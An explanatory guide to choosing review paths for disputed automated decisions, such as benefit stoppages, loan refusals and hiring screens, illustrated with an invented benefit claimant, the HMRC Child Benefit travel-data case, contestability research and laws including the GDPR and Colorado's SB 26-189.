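# Choosing who reviews a disputed automated decision: automated re-evaluation, specialist, policy, independent or regulator review

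## What the five review paths are and what each can change

When software refuses a loan, stops a benefit or suspends an account, the affected person, meaning the person the decision concerns, can usually ask for a review. Routing is the choice of who or what does the review. The operator is the organisation that made the decision and is responsible for it. A dispute is the affected person's request to change the decision because it is wrong, unfair or unlawful. The operator can have software decide the case again, give it to a trained specialist, or ask the people who own the underlying rule to examine the rule. A body outside the operator can also decide the case, and a regulator can investigate the operator.

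Published AI principles often include a way for people to challenge a decision without specifying what they may challenge. *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (University of Melbourne's Pursuit, 2021) lists three possible grounds: the data, the process the software followed, and the use of an algorithm at all. No single reviewer is well placed to deal with all three.

Ruth Keller, an invented claimant, is 61 and receives a disability benefit for a spinal condition. The benefit ends if a claimant spends more than thirteen weeks abroad, so the agency's software checks claimants against airline bookings. In June it finds a booking in Ruth's name for a flight abroad in early March and none for a return flight. It stops her payments and sends her a letter. Ruth had booked the flight to stay with her sister, but she fell ill the night before and never went to the airport. She has letters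 from a hospital clinic she attended in April and May.

In a similar case in Britain, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using Home Office travel records in August 2025 to look for families who had moved abroad while still claiming Child Benefit. The Detail, in *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, reported that the records included unused bookings, including one by a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

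### The five paths

A review of Ruth's case could change the case, the rule or the system, but few reviewers can change all three. The case is Ruth's own payment. The rule is the agency's practice of treating a booking as proof of travel. The system includes which data the agency uses and whether it stops payment before asking questions.

**Automated re-evaluation** is a second decision by software, with no person judging the case. It helps Ruth if the inputs have changed since June. If the airline has now supplied boarding records and the software reads them, it finds that she never boarded and her payments restart the same day. If it reads the booking file again, it stops her benefit again. Her clinic letters make no difference unless the agency has built the software to use them.

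**Specialist review** gives the case to a person with relevant expertise and the power to change the outcome. That person can read the letters, ring the clinic and restore the payments with arrears. The review doesn't change the rule, though, and next month's match may flag Ruth again unless someone records the specialist's finding where the software will use it.

The nearest British equivalent is mandatory reconsideration, the internal review of decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. For new claims it took a median of 43 days in April 2026, down from 79 a quarter earlier, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). People, not software, make the original decisions on this benefit, so the figure measures only the wait for a human reviewer. The review is also fairly limited, since the reviewer relies on the original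 assessment, and it can lower or remove an award as well as raise it (Scottish Commission on Social Security, *Literature Review*).

In **policy review**, the people responsible for the rule ask whether a booking is good evidence that someone has left the country. They need figures on all the matches, with Ruth's file serving mainly as an example. They could require a boarding record before any payment stops, which would protect everyone in her position. HMRC made a similar change after complaints, restoring the employment checks it had stopped, which compared travel records with tax data that could show claimants were still in the UK, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. A better rule would not get Ruth the money she is owed unless those responsible also ordered the agency to decide past cases again.

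**Independent review** gives the decision on Ruth's case to a body outside the agency. In Britain, a tribunal reviews social security decisions. It hears from both sides and can replace the agency's decision with its own, but a claimant must normally go through mandatory reconsideration first. The cases it closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). A win would restore Ruth's benefit but would not stop the data match.

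**Regulator review** examines the agency's conduct rather than Ruth's case. A public authority with investigative powers can demand test results and internal records, order the agency to stop using booking data, or fine it. It would not usually decide whether Ruth gets her money. Its orders are effective only as far as it can enforce them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the facial recognition company Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines from several European data protection authorities by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction.

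An audit can resemble a regulator review, but an auditor can only recommend changes, not order them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examined the whole Child Benefit exercise, not individual claims. The audit had effect because HMRC (2026) agreed that it had made errors and undertook to implement all the recommendations.

| Path | Who decides | Evidence they see | What they can change | Does the result bind? | Rough time |
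|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated re-evaluation | The operator's software | The data it can read, ideally corrected or newer | The case | Yes, until another reviewer replaces it | Seconds to a day |
| Specialist review | A trained person with power to change the outcome | The file, plus whatever Ruth sends or the reviewer finds | The case | Yes, on the operator; Ruth can take it further | Weeks to months |
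| Policy review | The people who own the rule or model | Results across many cases, the rule and its tests | The rule, and often the system; past cases only if they order a re-run | Yes, within the operator | Weeks to many months |
| Independent review | A tribunal or other body outside the operator's control | Both sides' evidence | The case | A tribunal's decision does, subject to further appeal; some ombudsmen only recommend | Most of a year |
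| Regulator review | A public authority | The operator's records, tests and practices | The rule and the system, rarely the case | Yes, where it has jurisdiction and can enforce | Months to years |

The specialist and tribunal times are based on the British benefit figures. The other times are order-of-magnitude estimates, which an operator should replace with figures from its own records.

The wait harms Ruth less if she is paid in the meantime. Suspending a decision's effect during review is called interim protection, and it can matter more to her than the choice between a six-week and a ten-week path. By contrast, HMRC initially stopped payments immediately in the cases it had identified, without telling people beforehand, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

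### Contesting a decision and asking for recourse

Suppose instead that Ruth did fly out in March, stayed five months and has just come home. In that case, the software was right, and any honest review will confirm it. She now needs to know how to get the benefit back, including what proof of return the agency accepts and whether she has to make a new claim.

Computer scientists call this second kind of help algorithmic recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a different answer. The name is confusing because in ordinary speech "recourse" covers any way of putting something right, including an appeal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contesting, which aims at a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*,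 distinguish them by the person's starting assumption. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while someone contesting it presumes that it may not be.

The distinction matters in practice because the two people need different information. A loan applicant who learns that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan can plan around that. A job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white has nothing to plan around, but he has a strong reason to contest the decision. Huang and Grote observe that the facts most useful for contesting tend to be ones people cannot change, such as race or age, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. In Ruth's case, "your benefit would have continued if you had returned within thirteen weeks" is sensible advice to a traveller, but it is useful to someone who never left only because it reveals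 the agency's mistake.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), on explanations of denied requests, shows that a correct reason can fail to tell the person what to change when a refusal has several independent grounds. If Ruth had returned home but had also missed a deadline for a medical form, proof that she was home would not restart her payments, even if the letter about her absence was accurate.

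A request for recourse therefore belongs with an adviser or in a new application, and sending it to review wastes everyone's time. Treating a report of an error as a request for recourse is worse. If Ruth says "I never left" and the operator replies with instructions for claiming again, she is left to deal with the operator's error.

Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. Triggering a review takes less evidence, only enough to show a serious possibility of error. Ruth's statement that she never boarded, supported by one clinic appointment, should easily be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues describe what can justify a reversal, including incorrect data about the person and relevant facts that the decision left out. Ruth has some of each, since the agency wrongly inferred her location from the booking and the software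 left out her hospital visits. An operator that demands full proof before opening a review will turn away people who could have found that proof during the review.

### Why the choice of path matters

Sending every dispute to a person can create a backlog when there are more disputes than people can handle, as has happened at the social security tribunal. It received 46,000 cases between April and June 2026 and closed 31,000. Its open caseload reached 129,000, 63% more than a year earlier. More appeals were coming in, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies found in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that disposal rates had been stable since 2020, so falling productivity was probably not the main trigger for the recent rise in tribunal backlogs.

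Extra staff help. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the minister Stephen Timms said that from October 2025 his department had cleared more reconsiderations than it received, while adding decision-making staff. But those staff cost money, and the time they spend on disputes that software could have settled correctly leaves less for disputes that need judgment.

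Sending every dispute to software avoids the queue for human review but risks repeating the original error. If HMRC had answered each complaint by rerunning its first match, with the same unused bookings and still no check against tax records, it would have got the same answers. Some legal systems give people a right to human review of certain decisions, regardless of the savings from automation.

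A human reviewer can repeat the error too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises Dutch benefit caseworkers, who formally have the final say. One participant in the research pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to explain in writing to quality assurance staff why they departed from the tool's recommendation. If the citizen's record is out of date and the caseworker does not catch it, an eligible person can lose a benefit even though a human made the final decision. When routing a dispute, whether the second reviewer is software or a person matters less than whether that reviewer will have better evidence than the first decision used, and enough time and freedom to act on it.

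Case-by-case review also doesn't fix a faulty rule. HMRC's 59% comes to about 14,000 families, and restoring their payments one at a time does not protect the next families from the same treatment. Some operators may prefer to correct only individual cases. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, one response was to make exceptions for individuals while resisting wider change, as Arkansas did over an algorithm that set hours of home care. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues for remedies that correct both outcomes and rules, and for an internal appeal unit backed by an outside body. On that view, Ruth's dispute should go both to a specialist, who can pay her, and to the owners of the rule, who can find out how many other claimants did not take their flights.

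Choosing the review path is itself a decision, and it can go wrong. If Ruth writes "your data is wrong", a sorting tool may send her to automated re-evaluation, which reads the same booking file. If she writes "this rule is absurd", her letter may go to the policy team, who agree with her and fix the rule from next month but don't pay her. Even on the correct path, typical British waits for reconsideration and tribunal total roughly ten months, and starting on the wrong path adds to that. The operator also has a stake in the routing. Huang and Grote note that it may not be in an institution's interest for people to find its errors, and whoever controls the routing can send awkward disputes where they will do the least damage.

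Canada's immigration department offers a precedent for giving a sorting tool its own safeguards. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes the department's triage system for temporary resident visas, which can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically but cannot refuse anyone. The system still went through a government assessment of automated decisions, at a level that requires peer review, basic bias testing, human override and a way for applicants to seek redress. According to the department's assessment, officers do not learn the triage rules. This keeps the software from swaying their judgment, but officers who cannot see why a file reached them will also find it harder to notice that it should have gone elsewhere. When a tool sorts disputes, someone has to be able to see why a dispute was sent to a particular review route and change that route, and Ruth has to know which route she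 is on.

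## Sorting disputes by what the person says went wrong

Most disputes arrive as a few lines in a letter or a web form, and whoever sorts them has to work out the ground of the dispute, meaning what the person thinks went wrong. Sorting by ground is useful because different grounds call for different evidence and different powers. For example, someone has to correct a wrong figure and decide again, while a reviewer who is bound to apply a rule can't do much if the rule itself is unreasonable.

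| Ground | How a person might put it | Where to send it first | When to add another path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | "I paid off that loan in May" | Correct the record, then automated re-evaluation | Specialist review if the operator doubts the correction |
| Correct data misread | "I booked the flight but never took it" | Specialist review | Policy review if the software misreads the same thing for others |
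| Relevant facts the system never considered | "I still have my drafts" | Specialist review | Policy review if the missing fact matters in many cases |
| An unreasonable rule | "Nobody needs a year's experience for this job" | Policy review | Specialist review if the operator allows exceptions |
| Discrimination or another fault across the system | "It turns down everyone my age" | Specialist review of the case and policy review of the system, together | Independent or regulator review if the operator denies the fault |
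| An unlawful or unexplained process | "Nobody will tell me why" | Specialist review, starting with a proper statement of reasons | Regulator review if the operator gives none |

### Six disputes

Huang and Grote describe a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. If the bank's file still includes a loan she has repaid, the bank can correct the file, rerun the software and give her an answer the same day. But they also list a wrong formula as a possible cause, and in that case rerunning the software repeats the mistake even with correct data. A wrong formula affects every applicant, so it belongs in policy review. Aisha can't tell from her letter which error occurred, but a bank employee can by redoing the calculation by hand.

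Ruth Keller's flight booking was real, so there is nothing in it to correct. But the agency misread it as proof that she travelled, so a specialist should review her dispute.

Suppose a school accuses a student of cheating because its software flagged her essay. She has handwritten notes and a version history of the file, which Freiesleben and colleagues give as examples of evidence that should overrule such a decision. Software that reads only the finished essay can't consider this evidence, so running it again is pointless, however good it is at judging essays, and a teacher should look at the notes.

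Kyle Behm's case, which Huang and Grote take from earlier work on the right to explanation, concerned discrimination. Behm had bipolar disorder. The complaint was that employers' software used personality tests that screened out people with certain mental health conditions and were irrelevant to the low-skill service jobs he wanted. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work. A specialist could weigh those reports, but that would not help the next applicant who scored poorly and had no such reports. Policy reviewers should decide whether to use the test at all, and if the employer simply defends it, an outside body should decide.

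If an insurer declines an applicant and gives only "internal policies" as the reason, the applicant can't say what went wrong. A sensible routing rule counts the missing reason as a ground for review and sends the case to a specialist, who has to look at it and state the actual reason. If the insurer refuses this review, the applicant can go to the regulator.

Dana, also invented, applies for a flat, and the letting agency's screening software rejects her over two evictions. One belongs to a stranger with the same name. The other is hers, but her landlord evicted her for reporting him to the housing inspectors, and the software counts all evictions alike. If her whole dispute goes to automated re-evaluation, the agency deletes the stranger's eviction, the software rejects her again over the other one, and the dispute closes. If it all goes to the policy team, the stranger's eviction may stay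 on her file for months while they decide how to treat retaliatory evictions. The agency should split the dispute, correcting the record and rerunning the software at once while the policy team considers retaliatory evictions. One named person should keep the dispute open until Dana has an answer on both. If the rerun still rejects her, she also needs a specialist to decide her case, because the flat may be let to someone else before the policy changes.

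### What a person has to know to state a ground

Aisha could spot the error in her record only if she knew what debt the bank had on file. People usually know only the facts they entered themselves, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, while a lender also uses its own account histories and public records, which may belong to someone else. Huang and Grote conclude that for data errors the operator should ask the person to check the record instead of offering a sophisticated explanation. Checking takes little effort and catches errors that an explanation would reveal only by luck.

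To dispute a decision, a person needs to know more than which categories of data it used. Kerry Thornhill, a researcher whose comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information", which gives her nothing specific to dispute. If she learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can object that she has worked for fourteen, that her apprenticeship should count, or that four months says little about whether she can do the job. She needs to know both figures, but she doesn't need to know that these objections belong on different review paths.

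Thornhill also separates the factors behind the software's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A recruiter may reject a low-scoring applicant because of the score or because the post was already filled. Disputing the score is worthwhile only in the first case.

Knowing the reason for a decision doesn't guarantee that a person can dispute it effectively. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways that contesting a decision can fail. The person may get no explanation, or one they can't check. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or reach a reviewer who has no stated standard for deciding. They may also win and find that nobody corrects the record. Stewart argues that most law and research deals with the missing explanation and neglects the other four problems.

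### Why explanations rarely show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define precisely what "wrong" can mean here. A bank wants to know whether a loan applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It holds recorded facts about her, x̃, which may differ from the true facts, x. Its model uses the recorded facts to estimate the probability of repayment, p̂(x̃), and the bank lends if the estimate is above a threshold, τ. In the strongest sense, a refusal is wrong if she would have repaid. In a weaker sense, it is wrong if the true probability of repayment for someone with her true facts, p(x), is above τ although the bank's estimate is not. By choosing a threshold, the bank accepts that it will turn away some people who would have repaid, but this does not mean it accepts errors in the probabilities.

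The usual explanation methods don't establish an error in either sense. For example, a counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the outcome, such as "With $200 more income, you would have got the loan." The applicant may reply that she and someone with $200 more are so alike that they should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show whether both applicants should get the loan or neither should.

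A method called LIME has a similar weakness. It fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the case, to show which way each fact pushes the result. If asking for a bigger loan appears to improve the applicant's chances, the model may well be inaccurate for somebody like her, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Another method, Anchors, finds a few facts that are enough to keep the decision the same for most similar people. If those facts conflict with common sense, that can indicate a wrong decision about someone similar, but it doesn't show that the decision about her is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these results even when they assume that the person's common sense is right. Often it isn't; for example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

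Huang and Grote are more hopeful about discrimination complaints, where a counterfactual about race may be enough by itself to justify a review. This is consistent with Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave discrimination aside and ask only whether the bank's beliefs about a person are accurate. Someone who complains of discrimination needs to show that race changed the decision, whether or not the employer misjudged her ability.

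That particular explanation is hard for her to get, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and an operator can choose a harmless one, such as "with a PhD, you would have got the job". Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. A black woman might find that changing only her race or only her sex leaves the rejection in place, while changing both gets her the interview. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

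Besides wrong data and neglected facts, Freiesleben and colleagues would let people cite disagreement between equally good models as grounds for a dispute. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting point of a random number generator, so the bank could easily have ended up with a different model that performed just as well. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse Aisha while 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

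They treat this as evidence that can justify a reversal. It seems a better reason for opening a review than for reversing the decision, since most of the models still refuse her. The calculation also assumes that the bank has her facts right and has no good reason to prefer its own model. When equally good models disagree about someone, the case should go to a specialist, because a second model's answer would depend largely on which model was chosen.

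### Letting people test the decision

Stewart's remedy is to let people try the software themselves. He collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions, from 2012 to 2025, and compared cases where the challengers had obtained some evidence of how the system behaved with cases where they had none. Among the finished cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 with evidence and 1 of the 11 without it. Four challengers had received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

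These numbers can't show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart notes that lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and that people with strong cases may be more likely to get access in the first place. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway. He also did all the sorting himself. The cases do support the more modest point that an explanation is a poor substitute for something a person can check.

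Under his proposal, someone who gets an adverse decision has 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the software. She can enter up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the resulting scores, but not the model's workings. The operator has to run these tests on the same version of the model that made the decision. Maria, his example, is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring screen where 0.60 is a pass. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58, which is still a rejection. She would have grounds for appeal if either change turned the rejection into a pass or raised her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Neither result would reverse the decision, because the employer could still try to justify the difference.

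A test of this kind is a counterfactual that the person chooses, so the operator can't pick a harmless one. But the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues still applies. If Aisha adds $200 to her income and gets the loan, she has learned only that she was close to the threshold. But if she enters the debt she really has and gets the loan, she has shown that the bank's mistake changed the outcome. They favour access for that purpose, and on their account she has a case for reversal once she proves that the corrected figure is true. Testing is therefore most useful in disputes about wrong data or discrimination. It does little for Ruth or the student, because the software has no field for their evidence.

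Some people won't know what to test. Behm, for example, may not have realised that his condition had anything to do with the personality test. Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers who can ask the right questions, as a doctor does with a patient who can't explain a headache. Stewart proposes running a standard set of 10 to 15 tests automatically and leaving the rest of the 50 for the person's own hunches.

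One objection is that people could use the tests to game the model. Someone who learns that a graduation year is worth 0.29 points can leave it off the next application, and Huang and Grote note that people with money and education are likely to be best at this. Stewart relies on the limit of 50 tests to prevent gaming, and for sensitive areas such as fraud detection he would allow tests only through licensed representatives. He also points out that US civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords without ruining the housing market. But he wants people to share their results so that patterns come to light, which weakens the limit, because a thousand rejected applicants who pool 50 tests each have 50,000. Pooling helps people find discrimination, but it also makes the model's boundaries easier to work out.

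Operators can also game the tests by programming their software to behave well whenever it recognises one, much as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators, records of any difference between test and live processing, and penalties.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that test access may expose proprietary information, and Huang and Grote cite work showing that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers. The strength of this trade-secret objection depends on what the person is asking for. Aisha's own debts are not the bank's secret, and neither is the result of one rerun with a corrected figure, which the bank owes her anyway. The objection is strong against thousands of free-form tests, but a caseworker or regulator could run those and report the results. Where an operator can't support any form of checking, Freiesleben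 and colleagues question whether it should automate the decision at all.

It is uncertain whether people already have a right to this. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, arguably covers test access and information about disagreement between models. In Stewart's view, the GDPR's right to contest has in practice produced only explanations. An operator that wants useful disputes can show people their data and rerun corrected cases now, without waiting for the courts.

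### Colorado separates data from scores

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) puts part of this sorting into law for automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the operator must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The operator must also tell the person how to find out which types of data were used and where they came from.

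The person then has two separate rights. She can correct personal data that is factually wrong or materially inaccurate, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can also ask for the decision to be reconsidered by a trained person with authority to override it, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

There is a good argument for that exclusion. A bank statement can settle whether a loan was repaid, but a credit score is the lender's own estimate, and scores would soon be worthless if people could have them corrected on request. People usually complain that a score rests on bad data, which calls for correction, or that the lender shouldn't have relied on it, which calls for review. But the provision on correction doesn't itself require the operator to decide again once the data is right, so a person in Aisha's position should ask for both correction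 and review. Better still, the operator should treat every accepted correction as a request for a new decision.

The line between a factual error and a disputed prediction is hard to draw when software guesses at a fact and stores the guess as a fact. Suppose a law like Colorado's covered Ruth. If the agency's file records that she "left the country" on a date in March, she can demand a correction because the statement is false. If the file gives a 93% likelihood that she is abroad, the agency can call that a prediction, and her only remedy is a review. Ruth's situation is the same in both cases, so her rights shouldn't depend on the design of a database. Colorado's law also exempts some legally required fraud controls, and a benefit agency might argue that its data match qualifies.

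An operator may withhold trade secrets from the person, but it must tell her that it is withholding something. Much else depends on the state's detailed rules. The August draft of those rules would have required notices to give the principal reasons for the outcome and the system's specific role, and would not have accepted vague references to "internal policies" (MultiState, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, 2026). Such a notice would have helped Omar. The Attorney General adopted the final rules on November 19 (Staney, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, 2026).

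The Colorado General Assembly also exempted administrative routing and customer service triage that don't materially influence a person's access to a service. A tool that sorts disputes may well qualify. This is a little odd, because sending a dispute to a reviewer who can't help may determine the outcome.

### Who should pick the path

Colorado's law leaves it to the person to ask for correction or review, but most operators sort disputes themselves. The US Department of Veterans Affairs goes furthest in letting the person choose. Under a law that Congress passed in 2017, which took effect in 2019, a veteran who disagrees with a decision on a benefit claim has three options. She can file a supplemental claim if she has new and relevant evidence, such as a doctor's letter the department hasn't seen. She can ask for a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee reviews the same record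 and accepts no new evidence. Or she can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a judge decides. When the system began, the department aimed to complete supplemental claims and higher-level reviews in 125 days on average, and the simplest board appeals in a year.

People decide these claims, but the design is instructive for automated decisions too. The veteran mainly has to know whether she has anything new to show, which most people can answer, and she doesn't have to diagnose the error. Ruth could say at once that she has clinic letters, but she would struggle to say whether the agency had used bad data or misread good data. Even people who study these systems might disagree about that.

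Letting people choose their own reviewer can also go wrong. If a veteran has a doctor's letter that the agency hasn't seen and asks for a higher-level review, the reviewer can't consider the letter. She can usually file a supplemental claim afterwards, but she has lost months. None of the three options is a way to get a bad rule rewritten, either. An operator can see patterns that a claimant can't, such as four hundred other people making the same complaint this month, which is a reason to bring in the owners of the rule.

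The operator's wider view is useful, but the operator may prefer whichever review path causes it the least trouble. A workable compromise is to ask claimants the veterans' question, whether they have something the operator hasn't seen, and also whether they think the facts or the rule is wrong. The operator then proposes a path and explains why. It can add a path to the one the claimant asked for, as with Dana's evictions, but it can't remove one without the claimant's agreement.

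### When the ground is unclear

Many letters will say only "this is wrong, please help". The safe default for these is specialist review, because a specialist can telephone the person, correct a figure, read a document and pass a bad rule to the policy team. Sorting mistakes are harder to fix on the other paths. Specialist review takes more staff time, though, and makes some people wait weeks for a correction that software could have made in seconds. An operator can avoid part of that delay by rerunning the software at once whenever a letter contains a checkable correction. If the rerun favours the person, she gets the result immediately; otherwise, the dispute stays with the specialist.

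The form should ask people to describe what happened in their own words, and the operator should assign the category. Someone who ticks "data error" because it is the first box on the list has not given up her other grounds. The specialist should always get the original letter, since a category can omit the detail that matters.

An operator's records usually show when it has misclassified a dispute. The clearest sign is a specialist or tribunal relying on something in the person's first letter to reverse a decision that automated re-evaluation had recently confirmed. Another is a rerun with exactly the same inputs as the original decision, which means that nobody added whatever the person was complaining about. A third is the person writing back with the same complaint in stronger words. An operator that counts those letters as new disputes will miss the connection and record one badly handled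 dispute as two quick decisions.

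## Disputes that should not stay automated

Knowing what went wrong in a case helps an operator find a reviewer who can fix it, but the operator also has to decide which disputes software should never close by itself. An exclusion rule takes a class of disputes out of automated re-evaluation, however cheap and quick that is. The law sets some of these rules, and the operator has to choose the rest.

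### What the law already requires

Some of the main legal duties require a human to get involved before a decision takes effect, while others require this only after the affected person asks.

| Law | Decisions covered | What brings in a person | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision itself, unless an exception applies | Before the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards on request |
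| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | The affected person's request; stricter limits for sensitive data | Usually afterwards, on request |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) (EU) | Online platforms' decisions on content and accounts, except at most small firms | A complaint | When the platform decides the complaint |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decisions about people who work through apps, including the self-employed | Any restriction, suspension or closure of an account; for other decisions, a request | Before a suspension or closure; otherwise on request |
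| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses' automated decisions on lending, housing, education, work and health care | An opt-out, or an appeal if the business offers one instead | Before the decision, or afterwards on appeal |
| Colorado's Act | Decisions in similar areas, plus insurance and public benefits, that software materially influences | The affected person's request after an adverse outcome | Afterwards, if commercially reasonable |

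Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an operator may fully automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the article to credit scores in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank employee can't correct a score that another company calculated, so the dispute may have to go to the agency as well as the bank.

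In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an operator could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention.

Since February 2026, Britain has allowed operators to automate most significant decisions, provided that they tell the person affected, hear any objections and give access to a human on request. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The weakness of this approach is that people have to ask for a human reviewer, and those who most need one may be the least likely to know that they can.

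The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. It is unclear whether staff must read every complaint or only supervise the process.

The Platform Work Directive is the strictest of these laws. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can't waive that protection. She can also ask for a review of other decisions and should get a written answer within two weeks. But a directive works through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by December 2, 2026, so her protection depends partly on what her country has done.

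California lets businesses either allow people to opt out of an automated decision beforehand or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn it. Further exceptions apply to some hiring and pay decisions. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many automated systems may fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. The rules also apply only to software that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it, while Colorado's Act extends to software that helps a person decide.

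### When Colorado owes a review

In Colorado, people have a right to a review if they have had an adverse outcome, which the Colorado General Assembly defined as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces access to something in a covered area, such as credit or housing. Worse prices or terms count if they are likely to materially limit that access. The Colorado Act doesn't cover content moderation, so it gives someone in Denver no right to human review when a social media company suspends her account over a post, though someone in Dublin would have that right under the Digital Services Act.

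A person's involvement in the original decision doesn't necessarily remove the right. According to Staney, the adopted rules presume that a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. A manager can probably rebut this with evidence that she also interviewed the candidates and read their work, but not if she hired the top name on the list without looking at anything else. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a careful manager's involvement could take the decision outside Article 22.

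The adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They therefore apply to automated decisions about existing accounts, such as sending an overdue credit card debt to a collector.

Once someone asks for a review, the operator has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review. AI may not assist in it. The August draft already included those periods, and the American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) noted that they matched California's. A company that works in both states can therefore use the same timetable.

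The operator can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable. The Act leaves that phrase undefined, but the adopted rules spell out when a company can decline, as PYMNTS reports. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft from August, shows how the department approached the question. It listed seven factors for operators to weigh together:

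- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the outcome can be reversed
- how much a look at the evidence would add
- the operator's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

The August draft required the operator to prove, with specific evidence, that a review was unreasonable. Review was presumed reasonable when the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. To rebut that presumption, the operator had to show that the review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The department revised the draft before adopting the rules in November, so an operator should take the exact test from the adopted text.

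The draft's examples show how much the required review could vary. In one, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that she won't pay. The software counted rental violations without recording that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. Checking the software would be pointless because it has no access to that fact, so a person has to read her evidence. In a second version, her data is correct and her record is spotless, which suggests that the software has malfunctioned, so the reviewer has to examine it. If the company can't fix the software, someone has to decide her case afresh from the evidence.

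The third example is a shopper who applies for a store credit card at the checkout and is refused. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked as intended and that the shopper's credit score was below the store's threshold. Nobody has to look at the evidence behind the score. If the score was low because it included a stranger's debt, this review would miss the error, and the shopper would also have to ask for a correction. The draft did let people have the decision made again with corrected data.

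The presumption in the draft has two weak points. First, it requires harm that is both severe and irreversible, but the lease example applies it to any loss of housing, without asking whether the tenant could find another flat. A benefit agency could argue that a stopped payment is reversible because it can pay arrears later. Second, the presumption exempts reviews that can't change the outcome. An operator with a rigid rule, such as refusing everyone with a credit score below 580, might claim that no evidence could help. But the Act requires a reviewer with authority to override the decision, so a rigid rule alone shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

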